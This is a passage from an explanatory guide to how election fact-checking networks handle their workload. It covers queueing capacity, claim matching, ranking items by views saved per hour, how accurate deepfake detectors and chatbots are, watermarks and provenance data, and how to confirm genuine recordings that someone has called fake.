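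A few long checks can delay every check queued behind them. If nine in ten checks in the earlier single-checker example, at 90% utilisation, take 48 minutes and the tenth takes almost nine hours, the average check still takes 96 minutes. The checker is no busier than before, but the average time to a finding rises from 16 hours to 25. Giving long checks their own queue and staff would stop them from delaying the short ones.

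Septiaji said in May 2024 that his colleagues had seen audio and video deepfakes but nothing serious, so the 2024 figures come from a load that was mostly other material. A network with the same staff would have a lower capacity if cloned voices made up more of its load. An editor who starts from the 400 to 500 figure for the next election would need to reduce it to allow for the extra time she expects those checks to take.

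Checking a hoax becomes less useful the longer it waits, because people see most viral posts soon after they appear. In the simple model, an item can wait as long as necessary without this loss. VOI (2024) describes a screenshot on X that seemed to show Anies Baswedan winning the presidential race with 41% in a quick count, an early estimate of the result from a sample of polling stations. The pollster whose logo appeared in the picture called it a hoax. By 5:30 p.m. on the day after the vote, the post had about 2.4 million views. A team that checks items strictly in order of arrival would have left a post like this until it had checked everything already in the queue.

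In the model, the backlog grows without limit when utilisation is above 100%. In practice, editors drop old items as they lose their value, so the backlog stops growing once editors discard the excess as fast as it builds up. A team may therefore have only 20 open items while most of what reaches it goes unchecked, which is another reason to log the items that nobody takes up.

Many incoming claims also don't need a check. Marsiela said that CekFakta can test statements about results, achievements or targets, but not promises. The ministry sorted posts too, but to decide which ones to have removed. BenarNews' *Tech giants removed 12M posts spreading disinformation on Indonesian election* (2024) reports that the ministry identified 3,235 posts as hoaxes, had platforms remove 1,923 and left the other 1,312 online with a flag because it did not consider them harmful. The minister called some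 of these outlandish but did not otherwise explain the decision. Fact-checkers should be wary of adopting a government's idea of harm, especially in an election where the government's neutrality is in dispute. But if they could set aside the same share, about 40%, by their own standards, 13.5 claims a day would fall to about eight, and the average time to a finding in the example would drop from 16 hours to under four.

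Other subjects reduce the capacity available for election claims, since a fact-checking network keeps checking scams and health rumours during a campaign. Of CekFakta's 2,268 articles in early 2024, 37.5% were about the presidential election and another 13.7% about politics. The rest dealt with foreign affairs, fraud, disasters and other topics. If the network in the example spent half of its 15 daily checks on other subjects, 7.5 election claims a day would take up all of the remaining capacity, and the network could not achieve the three-hour average in the table. The split can also depend on which staff happen to be free. Alamsyah and colleagues found that 57.5% of the checks at Suara.com, a national news site, were about entertainment and celebrities, because the site had no dedicated fact-checkers and the entertainment desk had the most spare time.

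The calculation also gives every item the same weight. Shortly before the vote, Muhtadi and Wihardja (2024), in *Deepfakes and Selective Belief*, showed a representative sample of Indonesian voters a fake recording in which the party leader Surya Paloh scolds Baswedan, the candidate his party supported. Of those asked, 23.2% said they had come across it before, and 17.6% thought the conversation had really taken place. In the example, that recording counts as one of 135 items, the same as a video that a few hundred people saw. A network that checked 11% of the day's videos, including that one, would have done more for voters than a network that checked half of them but missed it.

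## Choosing what to check first

An editor with more suspect items than her reporters can check needs a procedure for choosing among them. She starts with the steps that take the least work, removing items that repeat something her network has already checked and then those that contain nothing to check. She ranks the rest by how many more people will see them, how much harm they could do, how likely a finding is before the vote, and how many hours of work they need.

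### Matching items to earlier checks

Claim matching begins when software computes a fingerprint of the file, a short code derived from its contents, and looks it up among the fingerprints of items the network has already checked. An ordinary file hash changes completely if one pixel changes, so it finds only exact copies. Perceptual fingerprints tolerate small changes. To compute a simple one, the software shrinks an image to a grid of eight by eight cells and records whether each cell is lighter or darker than the average, which gives 64 ones and zeros. If the fingerprints of two images differ in only a few places, one image is probably a resized or compressed copy of the other. For video, the software does the same with frames taken at intervals.

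Fingerprints fail when someone re-records a clip or attaches the same story to a new picture, so the next step is to compare text. Software transcribes any speech, adds the caption, and searches for similar text in earlier fact-checks. *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (2026) describes a plug-in that searches a database of known fakes for the first 100 characters of a post and shows the user any match that scores above 40, with a link to the original debunk. A second service compares a longer stretch of the text. Other systems can match a post to a fact-check in another language. *SemEval-2025 Task 7* (2025), a research contest on this problem, used 28,000 social media posts and 206,000 previously fact-checked claims.

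A person then opens the earlier check to see whether the new post uses the same recording and makes the same claim about it. If it does, the tipline can reply at once. If nobody has checked the item yet, the software can still group its copies so that only one reporter works on them. *MultiClaimNet* (Panchendrarajan, 2025) built groups of this kind from 85,300 claims in 78 languages.

Matching can miss a copy that someone has cropped, mirrored, shortened or recorded from another phone's loudspeaker, and even a few misses can overload the reporters. In the earlier Indonesian example, 121.5 of the 135 videos a day were repeats, and the network had room for only 1.5 more checks a day. If matching missed 10% of the repeats, about 12 more items would reach the reporters each day. Missing 2% would be enough to exceed the network's capacity. The actual extra work is less than these figures imply,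 because a reporter who remembers the earlier check will stop early.

The opposite error is to match a genuine clip to an old fake. Many deepfake videos are made from real footage and can share nearly every frame with it. If the database contains only the fake, someone who submits the real speech may be told it is a deepfake, which would help the politician deny having said it. Text matching has a similar problem. *Multilingual vs Crosslingual Retrieval of Fact-Checked Claims* (2025) gives the example of a Spanish post whose correct match is a fact-check in Portuguese, while a similar English claim is about something else. The same photograph of a crowd can also appear with a false caption in one post and a true caption in another.

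A missed copy wastes a reporter's time, but a wrong match can lead the network to publish a false finding. It therefore makes sense to set the software's threshold low, so that it suggests many possible matches, and to have a person confirm any match before the network publishes it.

Networks rarely know how many matches between posts and already checked claims they miss. Fact-checkers usually link a check to only a few of the posts that repeat the claim, so a test set built from those links leaves out many correct pairs. *Large Language Models for Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Detection* (2025) explains that this makes it impossible to measure what share of true matches a system finds. To reduce the problem, six people judged 16,000 pairs of posts and claims by hand for the study.

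### Dropping what nobody can check

Many tips contain no claim that anyone could test. *WhatsApp Tiplines and Multilingual Claims in the 2021 Indian Assembly Elections* (Shahi and Hale, 2025) covers 580 text messages sent to the tiplines of Indian fact-checking organisations. Fact-checkers had marked 384 of them, or 66%, as out of scope, inconclusive or too vague. One user asked for the capital of India, and another mentioned a hospital's negligence without naming the hospital. Someone had to read each of these messages before setting it aside.

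Poynter's *How to Fact-Check Politics and the Media* offers three tests. The statement must come from a reliable source, contain at least one verifiable fact or figure, and still make sense out of context. These tests suit a politician's speech better than a leaked recording. The Weil clip would fail the source test because it is unclear whether she said those words. An editor should drop items that make no factual claim, but keep difficult items in the ranking and score them as having a low chance of a finding in time.

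### How fact-checkers say they choose

Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues report that Full Fact selects claims on matters of public debate, typically from major politicians and media outlets, and claims that could damage people's lives. It also checks claims that have spread widely, claims that are good examples of a deceptive tactic, and posts that Facebook and Instagram users have flagged. Full Fact excludes opinions, and says it also considers how often people repeat a claim, whether it can get a correction, whether the claim is new, and whether its checks cover the whole political spectrum.

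Other organisations weigh similar things less formally. *Misinformation as a Harm* (Sehat, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 23 fact-checkers in 15 countries. They mainly considered how much harm, especially physical harm, a claim could do, how likely it was to spread, and what difference a check could make. Most relied on individual judgment and discussion with colleagues. To make the choice more systematic, the paper presents a questionnaire on how far a claim divides people, how easily they could act on it, how believable it is, how likely it is to spread, and how far it exploits its audience.

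Fact-checkers favour claims that are novel or useful for teaching, so the claims they check are not a random sample of what circulates. A new kind of fake may therefore get more attention than its harm deserves, which may explain some of the rise in AI-related checks at Full Fact.

Full Fact's published criteria don't mention the hours a check will take. Leaving them out can put items in the wrong order.

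### Ranking by views saved per hour

An editor can combine the four factors in a single score:

score = views still to come × harm per view × chance of a finding in time ÷ hours needed

Suppose item A is a disputed audio recording that will get another 200,000 views before the vote. It needs eight hours of work and has a 50% chance of a finding in time. Item B is an old photograph with a false caption. It will get another 60,000 views, needs one hour of work and has a 95% chance of a finding in time. The editor judges that one view of either item does the same harm.

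| Item | Views still to come | Chance in time | Hours | Views saved per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200,000 | 50% | 8 | 12,500 |
| B | 60,000 | 95% | 1 | 57,000 |

B goes first, although A will reach more than three times as many people. In the eight hours that A needs, a reporter could check eight items like B and prevent 456,000 views, compared with an average of 100,000 for A. The calculation assumes that a finding prevents every remaining view. No finding does, but the order stays the same as long as a finding prevents the same proportion of views for each item.

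It also assumes that no views happen while the reporter is working. If views of both items halve every four hours, A will have 50,000 left when its check is finished, and its score falls to about 3,100. B loses only a sixth of its views during its one-hour check, so its score is still about 48,000. Fading views therefore reduce the score more when a check takes longer.

The score works less well near the deadline. Suppose that eight hours remain, one reporter is free, and A and B are the only items. Checking B first prevents about 57,000 views but leaves no time for A, while checking A prevents 100,000 on average. In such cases, the editor should compare whole plans for the remaining hours.

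### When a severe harm comes first

A would move ahead of B if each view of A did more than about 4.6 times as much harm as a view of B. For example, A might be a cloned voice that accuses a named polling official of destroying ballots and gives out her address, while B misstates a candidate's pension policy. If the editor rates a view of A as 20 times as harmful, A's score rises to 250,000. A would still come first if the chance of reaching a finding in time were only 12%.

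Cunliffe-Jones (2026), in *Fact-checking what matters*, offers a reason for such a large difference. In his model, which fact-checkers in Europe, Africa and the Middle East have tried since 2024, the checker asks whether a claim would leave people with a substantially false understanding, whether enough people believe it to cause a particular harm, and whether those people are able and motivated to act. One believer can be enough to cause violence, as when thousands of Americans believed the "Pizzagate" story about a child abuse ring in a Washington restaurant and one of them attacked the restaurant. A claim can change an election result only if thousands of people believe it and act on it. A pension rumour with 5,000 views is therefore unlikely to matter, but the official's address could be dangerous if as many people saw it.

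View counts alone are a poor guide to harm. Of the 112 British AI-related checks, 22 concerned items with at least a million views. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues judged that more than half of those items had little or no potential for specific harm. One of these, a video of a cruise ship dumping sewage, had 1.8 million views, but the comments showed that most viewers recognised it as fake. A fake video of a Conservative MP announcing his defection to Reform UK had only about 2,000 views but came up in Prime Minister's Questions.

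The method's weakness is that harm is the hardest factor to estimate and the one that varies most. Two editors might disagree by a factor of two about the hours a check will need, but by a factor of twenty about the harm the item could do. Cunliffe-Jones acknowledges that consistency between people and organisations is a challenge. A network can reduce the problem by agreeing in advance on a short list of harms that always take priority, such as threats to named people and false instructions about how to vote.

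### Ranking by "looks like AI"

Another possible rule is to check whatever seems most likely to be AI-generated. India's Deepfakes Analysis Unit takes in material on roughly this basis, since the public sends it audio and video they suspect is AI-generated (World Economic Forum, 2024). That suits a specialist unit, because other fact-checkers handle the rest.

Checking AI items first would have been a bad rule for a general newsroom in 2024. Only 12 of BOOM's 258 election checks involved AI, and the News Literacy Project's share was similarly small. In the British study, 46 of the 112 AI items (41%) could have caused a specific harm. If the same share applied to all of BOOM's checks, about 106 of them dealt with potentially harmful items, and only five of those involved AI. The rule would have delayed the other 101. Ranking by harm would have put mostly cheapfakes and miscaptioned footage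 at the top, so in 2024 a network needed reporters who could trace old footage more than it needed forensic experts.

The share of AI items has risen since, but the rule still doesn't work. When a quarter of a newsroom's checks involve AI, as at Full Fact, too many items carry the label for it to help decide which to check first. Most of the British AI items also had little or no potential for specific harm, in 24 cases because too few people believed them. The items that an editor can most easily spot as AI are often easy for viewers to spot too. A detector would also give a low score to a genuine recording that a politician has called fake, even though that recording may need an urgent check.

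Signs of AI are more useful after the ranking, when an editor decides whether to call a forensic expert and estimates how long the check will take.

### What each intake route misses

The ranking covers only what reaches the editor. People send a tipline what they doubt, so a fake that convinces everyone in a group may produce no tips. A few people can also send many of the tips. In Shahi and Hale's data, 13% of users (59 of 451) sent about a third of the tips (189 of 580). No user sent checked tips to more than one organisation, so each tipline had its own set of senders. Five tips on one line are therefore weak evidence of how far something has spread across the country. Tiplines do give early warning, since earlier research cited by Shahi and Hale found that much content reaches them before it appears in large public WhatsApp groups.

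A tipline's entry rules also exclude some reports. BestMediaInfo's *MCA's Deepfakes Analysis Unit launches WhatsApp tipline with Meta* (2024) reports that the unit's tipline accepted audio and video and offered support in English, Hindi, Tamil and Telugu. Senders could not use it to report a suspicious image or get help in Bengali or Marathi.

A platform's queue shows what spreads publicly there and what its users flag. Full Fact's selection leans towards Facebook and Instagram, partly because of its work for Meta. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues warn that their data cannot show how much AI disinformation each platform carries. A fake that spreads mainly on TikTok or X has to reach editors some other way.

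Many fakes in closed messaging groups never reach a checker, and those that do, like the Weil clip, come without a view count. An editor who enters only the views she can see will rank them near the bottom. She can avoid this by giving every item from a closed group a minimum estimate of reach, based on similar items that later became public. Shahi and Hale also mention a proposal for the user's own phone to compare images with fingerprints of debunked ones. This could identify a known fake inside an encrypted chat, but not a new one.

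Smaller languages are at a similar disadvantage. The 2021 elections took place in Assam, Kerala, Tamil Nadu, West Bengal and the territory of Puducherry, yet the only languages with at least 100 checked text tips were English, Hindi and Telugu. None of these is the main language of any of the four states. Checks also took longer in Telugu, averaging 3.2 days compared with 2.15 in English. If the hours of work rose in the same proportion, a Telugu item would score a third lower than an English one with the same reach and harm. Telugu items would also be less likely to get a finding in time, and would probably have smaller audiences. The score does what it is designed to do, but a network that follows it strictly will rarely check anything in a small language. Reserving a fixed number of checks for each language would prevent this, though it would save somewhat fewer views in total.

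### Automated ranking

Full Fact's head of AI, Andy Dudfield, said in April 2025 that its software detected perhaps half a million items a day that the charity could check, according to the newsletter News Machines. Full Fact has 15 full-time journalists. If each completed one check a day, they would cover about one item in 33,000, so software has to do most of the sorting. According to a newsletter from the International Fact-Checking Network, Full Fact's system can rank claims by how wrong they are, how believable they sound and how likely they are to make people act. Editors then decide what to work on.

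Amatya, V and Setty (2026), in *Calibrating Small Language Models for Claim Check-Worthiness Detection*, measured the errors of a ranking model that a fact-checking start-up uses in production. They tested it on 2,740 statements from the 2016 US presidential debates, of which human annotators had marked 725 as worth checking. The model's F1 score was 0.505. F1 combines the share of flagged claims that are worth checking with the share of claims worth checking that the model flags, and a perfect score is 1. If the two shares were equal, the model would miss about half of the claims worth checking, and about half of its flags would be wrong. On a second set of 317 English texts, it scored 0.547. Two large commercial models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, scored between 0.63 and 0.76 on the same tests, but Amatya, V and Setty considered models of that size too slow and expensive to run on every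 incoming claim.

They therefore added a correction. For each new claim, their software finds the most similar claims that people have already labelled, calculates the model's average scoring error on them, and adjusts the new score by that amount. Using ten similar claims, the production model rose to about 0.63 on the debates and 0.73 on the other set. The correction also introduced new mistakes. With another model, Gemma 3 4B, and three similar claims, it wrongly demoted a statement about the Middle East's control of prices. It also failed to recover "I have no loans from Russia", which that model had missed before the correction.

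These tests used text, so they show little about how well software would rank suspect recordings. The labels are also disputable, because fact-checkers disagree about what deserves a check. *Exploring Multidimensional Checkworthiness* (2024) calls the judgment subjective and even personal. A better model would therefore learn one group's priorities more exactly, and another newsroom might not share them.

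Editors see the unimportant claims that the software puts at the top of the list, but not the important ones it leaves out. In *FAccT-Checked*, a review of research on AI in journalism, Sorrentino, Barbini and Gatica-Perez (2026) argue that editorial judgment moves to language models through everyday use, without anyone adopting a policy. An editor who always works down the list from the top has handed the software much of the decision about what to check, even if she formally makes it.

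Regularly reviewing a random sample of the rejected items would show what the software misses. Suppose it discards 10,000 items a day, and an editor reads 100 of them and finds two that deserved a check. That suggests about 200 missed items a day, but the sample is so small that the true number could be anywhere from about 25 to 700. Repeating this every day for a week would narrow the range considerably, and sorting the results by language and intake route would show where most misses occur.

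## Establishing whether a recording is fake

Once an editor has assigned a recording, someone has to check whether it is genuine. India's Deepfakes Analysis Unit did this for the public during the 2024 general election, and its head, Pamposh Raina, has described the procedure.

### From a WhatsApp message to a report

The Misinformation Combat Alliance, a group of Indian fact-checkers, media outlets and civic technology organisations, runs the unit. DT Next's *MCA, Meta partner to launch WhatsApp tipline to detect deepfakes in India* gave the tipline's opening date as 25 March 2024. The tipline, a joint project with Meta, offered support in four languages. A bot asks each sender for the suspect audio or video and offers short clips on how to recognise synthetic media.

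Staff then review every file. If they suspect that AI produced any part of it, they run it through several detectors, some from partner companies and some free. When at least three detectors indicate AI manipulation, the unit sends the file to its forensic partners for expert analysis. The unit then writes an assessment report, publishes it on its website and sends it to the person who submitted the file.

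TimesTech's *MCA’s WhatsApp tipline has emerged as trusted resource to combat AI-generated misinformation* reports that the unit has seven detection and forensics partners. Another 12 partners are media organisations, which help with translation and tell the unit what is spreading in their regions. The unit judges only whether a clip contains AI-made material. Its media partners check whether the claim in the clip is true, and the unit includes their findings in its replies. The two findings can differ. For example, if a party used a cloned voice to put its leader's real speech into Tamil, the unit would correctly report an AI voice even though the clip did not misquote the leader.

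By August 2024 the unit had received hundreds of unique files, mostly videos. Over about 140 days, that is one to seven a day, few enough for staff to examine each one. Raina reports that full deepfakes were less common than videos with an added synthetic audio track. Some of the unit's findings also went to the companies whose tools people had misused. ElevenLabs, which sells voice-cloning software, banned a series of users as a result.

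Raina gives no turnaround times, so it is unclear from her account how often a report reached the sender before polling day. The unit's records might show this. Tattle, an Indian group that builds tools and datasets for work on harmful content, described in 2026 how it had organised them for public release. If the dataset includes submission and publication dates, anyone will be able to calculate the delay. Tattle also found that some files were hard to classify because the detection tools gave conflicting results.

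### What the three-detector rule achieves

Requiring three tools to agree protects the unit from any one tool's mistakes, provided the tools make different mistakes. Suppose five tools each catch 70% of fakes and wrongly flag 10% of genuine files, and 200 of every 1,000 files are fake. One tool alone would flag 140 fakes and 80 genuine files, so only 64% of its flags would be right.

If the tools err independently, the chance that exactly three of the five catch a given fake is 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3², or 31%, because there are ten ways to choose three tools from five. The chance is 36% for exactly four and 17% for all five. These add up to 84%, so the rule misses 16% of fakes. By the same calculation, the chance that three or more tools flag a genuine file is only 0.9%.

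| Rule | Fakes flagged (of 200) | Genuine files flagged (of 800) | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 2 of 5 | 194 | 65 | 75% |
| At least 3 of 5 | 167 | 7 | 96% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 106 | Fewer than 1 | Over 99% |
| Any of these, if the tools always err together | 140 | 80 | 64% |

The unit uses the rule only to decide which files go to the experts, so a wrong flag takes up some of their time. A missed fake is worse, because no expert sees it. A threshold of two might therefore be better whenever the experts have time to spare. They would receive 259 files instead of 174, and the unit would miss 6 fakes instead of 33.

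The result also depends on the base rate, the share of submitted files that are fake. The unit's base rate is probably high, because people send it files they already suspect and its staff screen them first. If only 5% of the files a newsroom tested were fake, 27% of a single tool's flags would be correct, compared with 84% of the flags on which three tools agreed.

If the tools always make the same mistakes, five of them are no more accurate than one. Real tools probably share some mistakes but not all. If their errors are perfectly correlated on half of all files and independent on the rest, about 78% of the flags are right.

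Detection tools are likely to share errors. Developers often train them on the same public datasets, so they learn the traces of the same few generators and miss the same new ones. Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, tested three open-source audio detectors that had scored almost perfectly on a 2019 collection of synthetic speech. On recordings from 2024, all three performed at or near chance. Most video detectors also assume that a manipulation lasts for the whole clip and affects only faces, so one altered face among several real ones can get past many of them. A poor copy of a recording also gives every tool degraded input.

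A network can reduce the overlap in its tools' errors by choosing tools that work differently. BitMind, a detection company, averages four neural networks with different designs and training histories in its image detector, expecting their errors to be only weakly related (Miyachi and Uys, 2026, *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*). Buyers usually can't see how commercial products work, though, and two brands might use the same underlying model. The only reliable check is to run all the tools on the same files, already known to be real or fake, and count how often they fail on the same ones.

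### How detectors perform on real material

The 70% and 10% in the example are invented, but there are now several measurements on recordings that people actually shared. One set of recordings came from TrueMedia.org, a non-profit that offered journalists and fact-checkers a free detection service from April 2024 and opened it to the public in September. Users could upload a file, paste a link or tag a bot on X. Chandra and colleagues combined these submissions with X posts flagged by Community Notes to build a test with 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, in 52 languages.

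AUC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine file. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUC of 1. For open-source models, AUC was 45% to 50% lower on the TrueMedia material than on the academic datasets their developers had used. Commercial tools did better, and as of December 2024 the best reached 78% accuracy on video, 82% on images and 89% on audio. The audio figure is probably too high, because some recordings were labelled as fake partly on the basis of commercial detectors' scores.

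The team's reviewers disagreed with one another on 7% to 9% of items, mostly over whether to mark something as unknown and almost never over whether it was real or fake. These figures measure agreement rather than accuracy, but they suggest that a trained person with time to search for the source still did better than the best software in 2024.

Audio detection often failed for ordinary reasons. After Chandra and colleagues retrained the open-source models on part of the new material, accuracy was about 7% lower in languages other than English, 8% lower with background noise and 18% lower with music. Music made the models miss many more fakes, and people who make fakes often add it. Raina describes the same difficulty with speech over noise or music at the Indian unit, where many submissions would have had more than one of these problems.

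A second test is closer to the work of an election desk. *Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) evaluated commercial detectors and chatbots in September 2025 on 232 images and 173 videos. These came from a database of political deepfakes, mostly American, that also contains authentic pictures someone had alleged were fake. Because most of the items were fake, a program that always answers "fake" is a useful baseline.

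| Tool | Accuracy on images | Fake images passed as real | Accuracy on videos | Fake videos passed as real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality Defender | 93.5% | 5.5% | Not tested | Not tested |
| AI or Not | 89.2% | 12.0% | 75.1% | 17.0% |
| Hive Moderation | 83.6% | 18.5% | 44.5% | 66.0% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5) | 84.6% | 18.0% | 68.8% | 36.9% |
| Always answering "fake" | 86.2% | 0% | 81.5% | 0% |

No commercial tool beat a program that labels everything fake on video accuracy, and only four of the nine tested did so on images. (The paper's text describes Hive's video errors as real clips called fake, but its figures only add up if they were fakes passed as real.) Several of the tools that failed could still rank fakes above genuine files reasonably well. Their makers' cut-off scores were wrong for this material, and a fact-checker can't find better ones without already knowing which files are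 fake.

Reality Defender had the best image result, but its figures imply that it wrongly flagged about four of the 32 genuine pictures, or one in eight. The sample is small, but if that rate held in a queue where 20% of images were fake, about a third of the tool's flags would be wrong. If 5% were fake, more than two thirds of the flags would be wrong.

The 2026 tests show progress and some of the same problems. *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) tested 36 detectors on 100 images chosen to be difficult, such as real photographs with one AI edit. Commercial services generally did best, followed by chatbot-type models and then open-source detectors. Again, some tools that ranked images well classified them poorly at the cut-off their makers had supplied.

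Miyachi and Uys, testing a detector made by their employer, BitMind, report an AUC of 0.915 on TrueMedia's images and 0.822 on its videos, slightly better than the best commercial tools of 2024. When set to wrongly flag only 1% of genuine videos, however, the detector caught 24% of the fake ones. In a queue of 1,000 videos with 200 fakes, it would flag 48 fakes and 8 genuine videos and miss the other 152 fakes. An editor could take a flag seriously but could conclude almost nothing from the lack of one.

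They argue that detectors lose accuracy because developers train them once while new generators keep appearing. In their own tests, later versions of the detector did better on output from generators that the oldest version had never seen, with AUC rising from 0.842 to 0.902 on images. This argument also favours buying a constantly updated product, which is what BitMind sells, but it is supported by Lin and colleagues' test, in which two of the government-funded detectors had become worse than guessing on images.

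Compression lowered the AUC of BitMind's image detector on one large test set from 0.936 to 0.855, and shrinking the images lowered it to 0.799. Lin and colleagues found that extra compression made little difference to most tools, probably because their files had already been degraded by passing through social media. Both results suggest that reporters should ask for the earliest copy they can get. In the Weil case, an hour spent finding someone who had the original file, rather than the nurse's re-recording, might have made the detector's result usable.

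### Asking a chatbot

Many voters now ask chatbots whether a recording is fake, and some reporters may be tempted to do the same. Between February and August 2026, the Brennan Center for Justice, an American law and policy institute, tested popular chatbots. Its researchers used AI tools to make convincing fakes, including a picture of someone stuffing a drop box with mail ballots and a government memo about millions of ineligible voters, then asked chatbots whether they were authentic. Most chatbots got it wrong, even about images they had generated themselves (Ahmed 2026, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*). Lawrence Norden, who co-wrote the study, said some chatbots linked the fake pictures to real events and credited them to photographers (Hendrix 2026, *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*).

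This seems to conflict with Lin and colleagues' test, in which GPT-5 had an AUC of 0.97 on images. The choice of images may explain the difference. Theirs had been public for months or years and fact-checkers had already dealt with them, so a chatbot with web access could find the answer, whereas nobody had written about the Brennan Center's fakes. A clip that appears three days before a vote is more like the Brennan Center's fakes, so that result is the better guide for an election desk.

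Chatbots also have trouble with genuine pictures. Columbia Journalism Review's *Why AI models are bad at verifying photos* describes a test in which researchers gave seven chatbots ten pictures by professional photojournalists and asked whether each was real, who took it, where and when. The chatbots often got it wrong, although a fact-checker could have found the answers fairly quickly with a reverse image search, which looks for other copies of a picture online. Chatbots can also reach the right verdict but explain it badly. Mother Jones' *AI Fakes Spread Disinformation. Is the Distrust They Create Even Worse?* (2026) reports that Grok, the chatbot on X, recognised a picture of the congresswoman Ilhan Omar in a headscarf as probably fake but misread the letters on the scarf, which were the watermark of the account that made the picture.

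### Marks that show where a file came from

AI output is easier to identify if the software that makes it also marks it. Content Credentials, a standard from the industry coalition C2PA, lets software attach a signed record of how someone made or edited a file. The signature shows whether anyone has changed the record since. SynthID, Google's watermark, adds a pattern to the image or sound itself that people cannot perceive but Google's software can read. A screenshot does not keep the attached record, but it often keeps the watermark.

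A watermark can settle a case quickly when it works. When BOOM checked the two pictures that made Narendra Modi's campaign stops look staged, Google's SynthID tool flagged both as made or edited with AI, Rizwan reports, and one also had a visible watermark from Gemini, Google's chatbot. For the supposed security-camera picture of a former MP in a rival party's office, BOOM relied on several detectors, one of which gave a 99.9% likelihood of AI generation. Such a score is a model's estimate and may be wrong. The watermark is much stronger evidence because Google's own tools put it there.

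Indicator, a publication about online deception, reported in 2026 that OpenAI, ElevenLabs and the Korean company Kakao were adopting SynthID, and that users could ask Gemini to check a file for Content Credentials. *California, European Union Enact Laws Requiring Embedded Data on AI-Generated Images* (Maxwell, 2026) describes rules that took effect in both places in August 2026. The California law requires companies to embed origin data in the images they generate and to offer a free public tool for detecting it. It first applied only to systems with more than a million monthly users, but a new law removed that threshold on 30 September, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026).

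Norden pointed out to Hendrix that the law does not require marks that other companies' tools can read. A reporter with an unfamiliar picture may therefore have to try one company's checker after another. Chatbots could do this for the public, but Ahmed (2026) reported in *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* that most still did not look for the marks in October 2026. Norden named Gemini as the exception. After August, it read the embedded data, did better at identifying AI images and told users when the data was inconclusive.

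If a file has no mark, a reporter learns nothing about its origin. The maker may have used a tool that adds no marks, removed the mark, or started from a screenshot. Deshmukh and colleagues note the huge quantity of unmarked synthetic media already circulating. Lin and colleagues warn that labels could make people trust unlabeled media, including cheapfakes and miscaptioned footage, which are made without a generator.

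A SynthID mark can also mislead, because it identifies material that AI has edited as well as material that AI has made. A photographer who uses a Google tool to remove a lamp post from a genuine crowd picture could end up with a marked file. Someone who wanted to discredit a real photograph could edit it this way and circulate the marked copy. So the reporter still has to find out what the AI changed, ideally by comparing the file with an earlier version.

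### Evidence from outside the file

Most of the remaining evidence has nothing to do with AI, and it often settles a case faster than forensic analysis. The first thing to look for is the original recording. TrueMedia's reviewers ran reverse image searches, searched for quotes from a clip or descriptions of the scene, and compared short videos with full-length versions. If the full speech shows a politician's mouth forming different words, the reporter can publish the two videos side by side, and readers can judge without trusting a detector's percentage score. She should still check who posted the longer version, because someone could have altered it too.

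Verifiers next check where and when the recording was made. In spring 2026 BOOM examined a video that supposedly showed security forces beating people with batons in West Bengal. It traced the footage to a Facebook page called Law TV, which had posted it in February during Bangladesh's parliamentary election. A vehicle in the video had a number plate in Bengali script, but Indian plates must use Latin script. As with the North Sumatra video, a detector would not have helped. Weather, shadows, shop names, uniforms and posters for an earlier election can also show where or when a video was filmed.

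Reporters also ask the person or organisation shown whether the material is genuine. How useful the answer is depends on whether anyone can check it. During the Tamil Nadu campaign, a magazine cover predicting a wave of support for the film star Vijay spread on X and Facebook. The magazine, *Frontline*, said it had published no such issue, and anyone could confirm this from its back issues. A candidate's denial of a private conversation, like the one in Slovakia's disputed recording, can't be checked against an archive, but a reporter can still ask questions whose answers can be checked. In the Weil case, she might ask whether the candidate met any donors that week, who else was in the room, and whether the details about the two hospitals match the party's plans.

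These methods work poorly for audio. A recording has no number plates or shadows, and when a cloned voice reads a new script, there is no original to find. Chandra and colleagues call it impossible to distinguish a highly skilled impersonator from an AI voice when the words are implausible for the speaker. That distinction matters less in an election than in a dataset, because voters want to know whether the candidate said the words, and a checker can answer that without knowing how the fake was made.

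### When a genuine recording is called fake

Verifiers must do the same work when a recording is real but someone with a reason to dismiss it says that AI made it. The liar's dividend usually means escaping blame for misconduct, but Trump's claim about the crowds at Harris's rallies denied evidence of his opponent's popularity (Atlantic Council, 2024). Either kind of claim takes seconds to make, and a network may need as long to answer it as to expose a deepfake. That work occupies a reporter and perhaps a forensic expert who could have been checking something false.

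Confirming that a recording is genuine can take longer than showing that it is fake, because detectors are worse at clearing a file than at flagging one. Suppose a disputed recording is as likely to be fake as genuine. If fewer than three of the five tools flag it, the chance that it is fake is still 14% if the tools err independently and 25% if they err together. A responsible editor would not publish "this recording is genuine" on that basis.

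False alarms also help people who deny genuine recordings. In the same example, the chance that at least one of the five tools flags a genuine file is 41%. A campaign could run a damaging but authentic recording through several free detectors and publish only the result that suits it. Networks should be careful about publishing a detector's score by itself as a finding, because this teaches readers to accept a screenshot of a score as proof.

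To confirm that a recording is genuine, a reporter asks for the original file from the device that made it, speaks to whoever recorded it, and looks for witnesses and other people's footage of the same event. A recording of a rally with thousands of phones in the audience is easy to confirm this way. A recording of a private conversation made by one person is much harder to confirm, and the source may be unwilling to come forward, so some genuine recordings will remain unconfirmed through polling day.

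In *The Liar's Dividend*, Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno gave more than 15,000 American adults reports of real misconduct by politicians, followed by invented responses from those politicians. Across five survey experiments, falsely claiming that the story was misinformation won back more support than staying silent or apologising. The claim worked when people had read about the scandal, but was largely ineffective when they had seen it on video.

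The researchers ran these experiments before 2024, when few people had seen a convincing synthetic video of a politician, so video may protect less against denial now. A survey also measures what people say minutes after reading about an unfamiliar scandal, not after weeks of argument between campaigns. But if the difference between text and video has lasted, a check helps most when the public has only a written account of a genuine recording. An editor might then achieve more by persuading the source to release the footage than by spending a day on forensic analysis.

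## Publishing the finding before people vote

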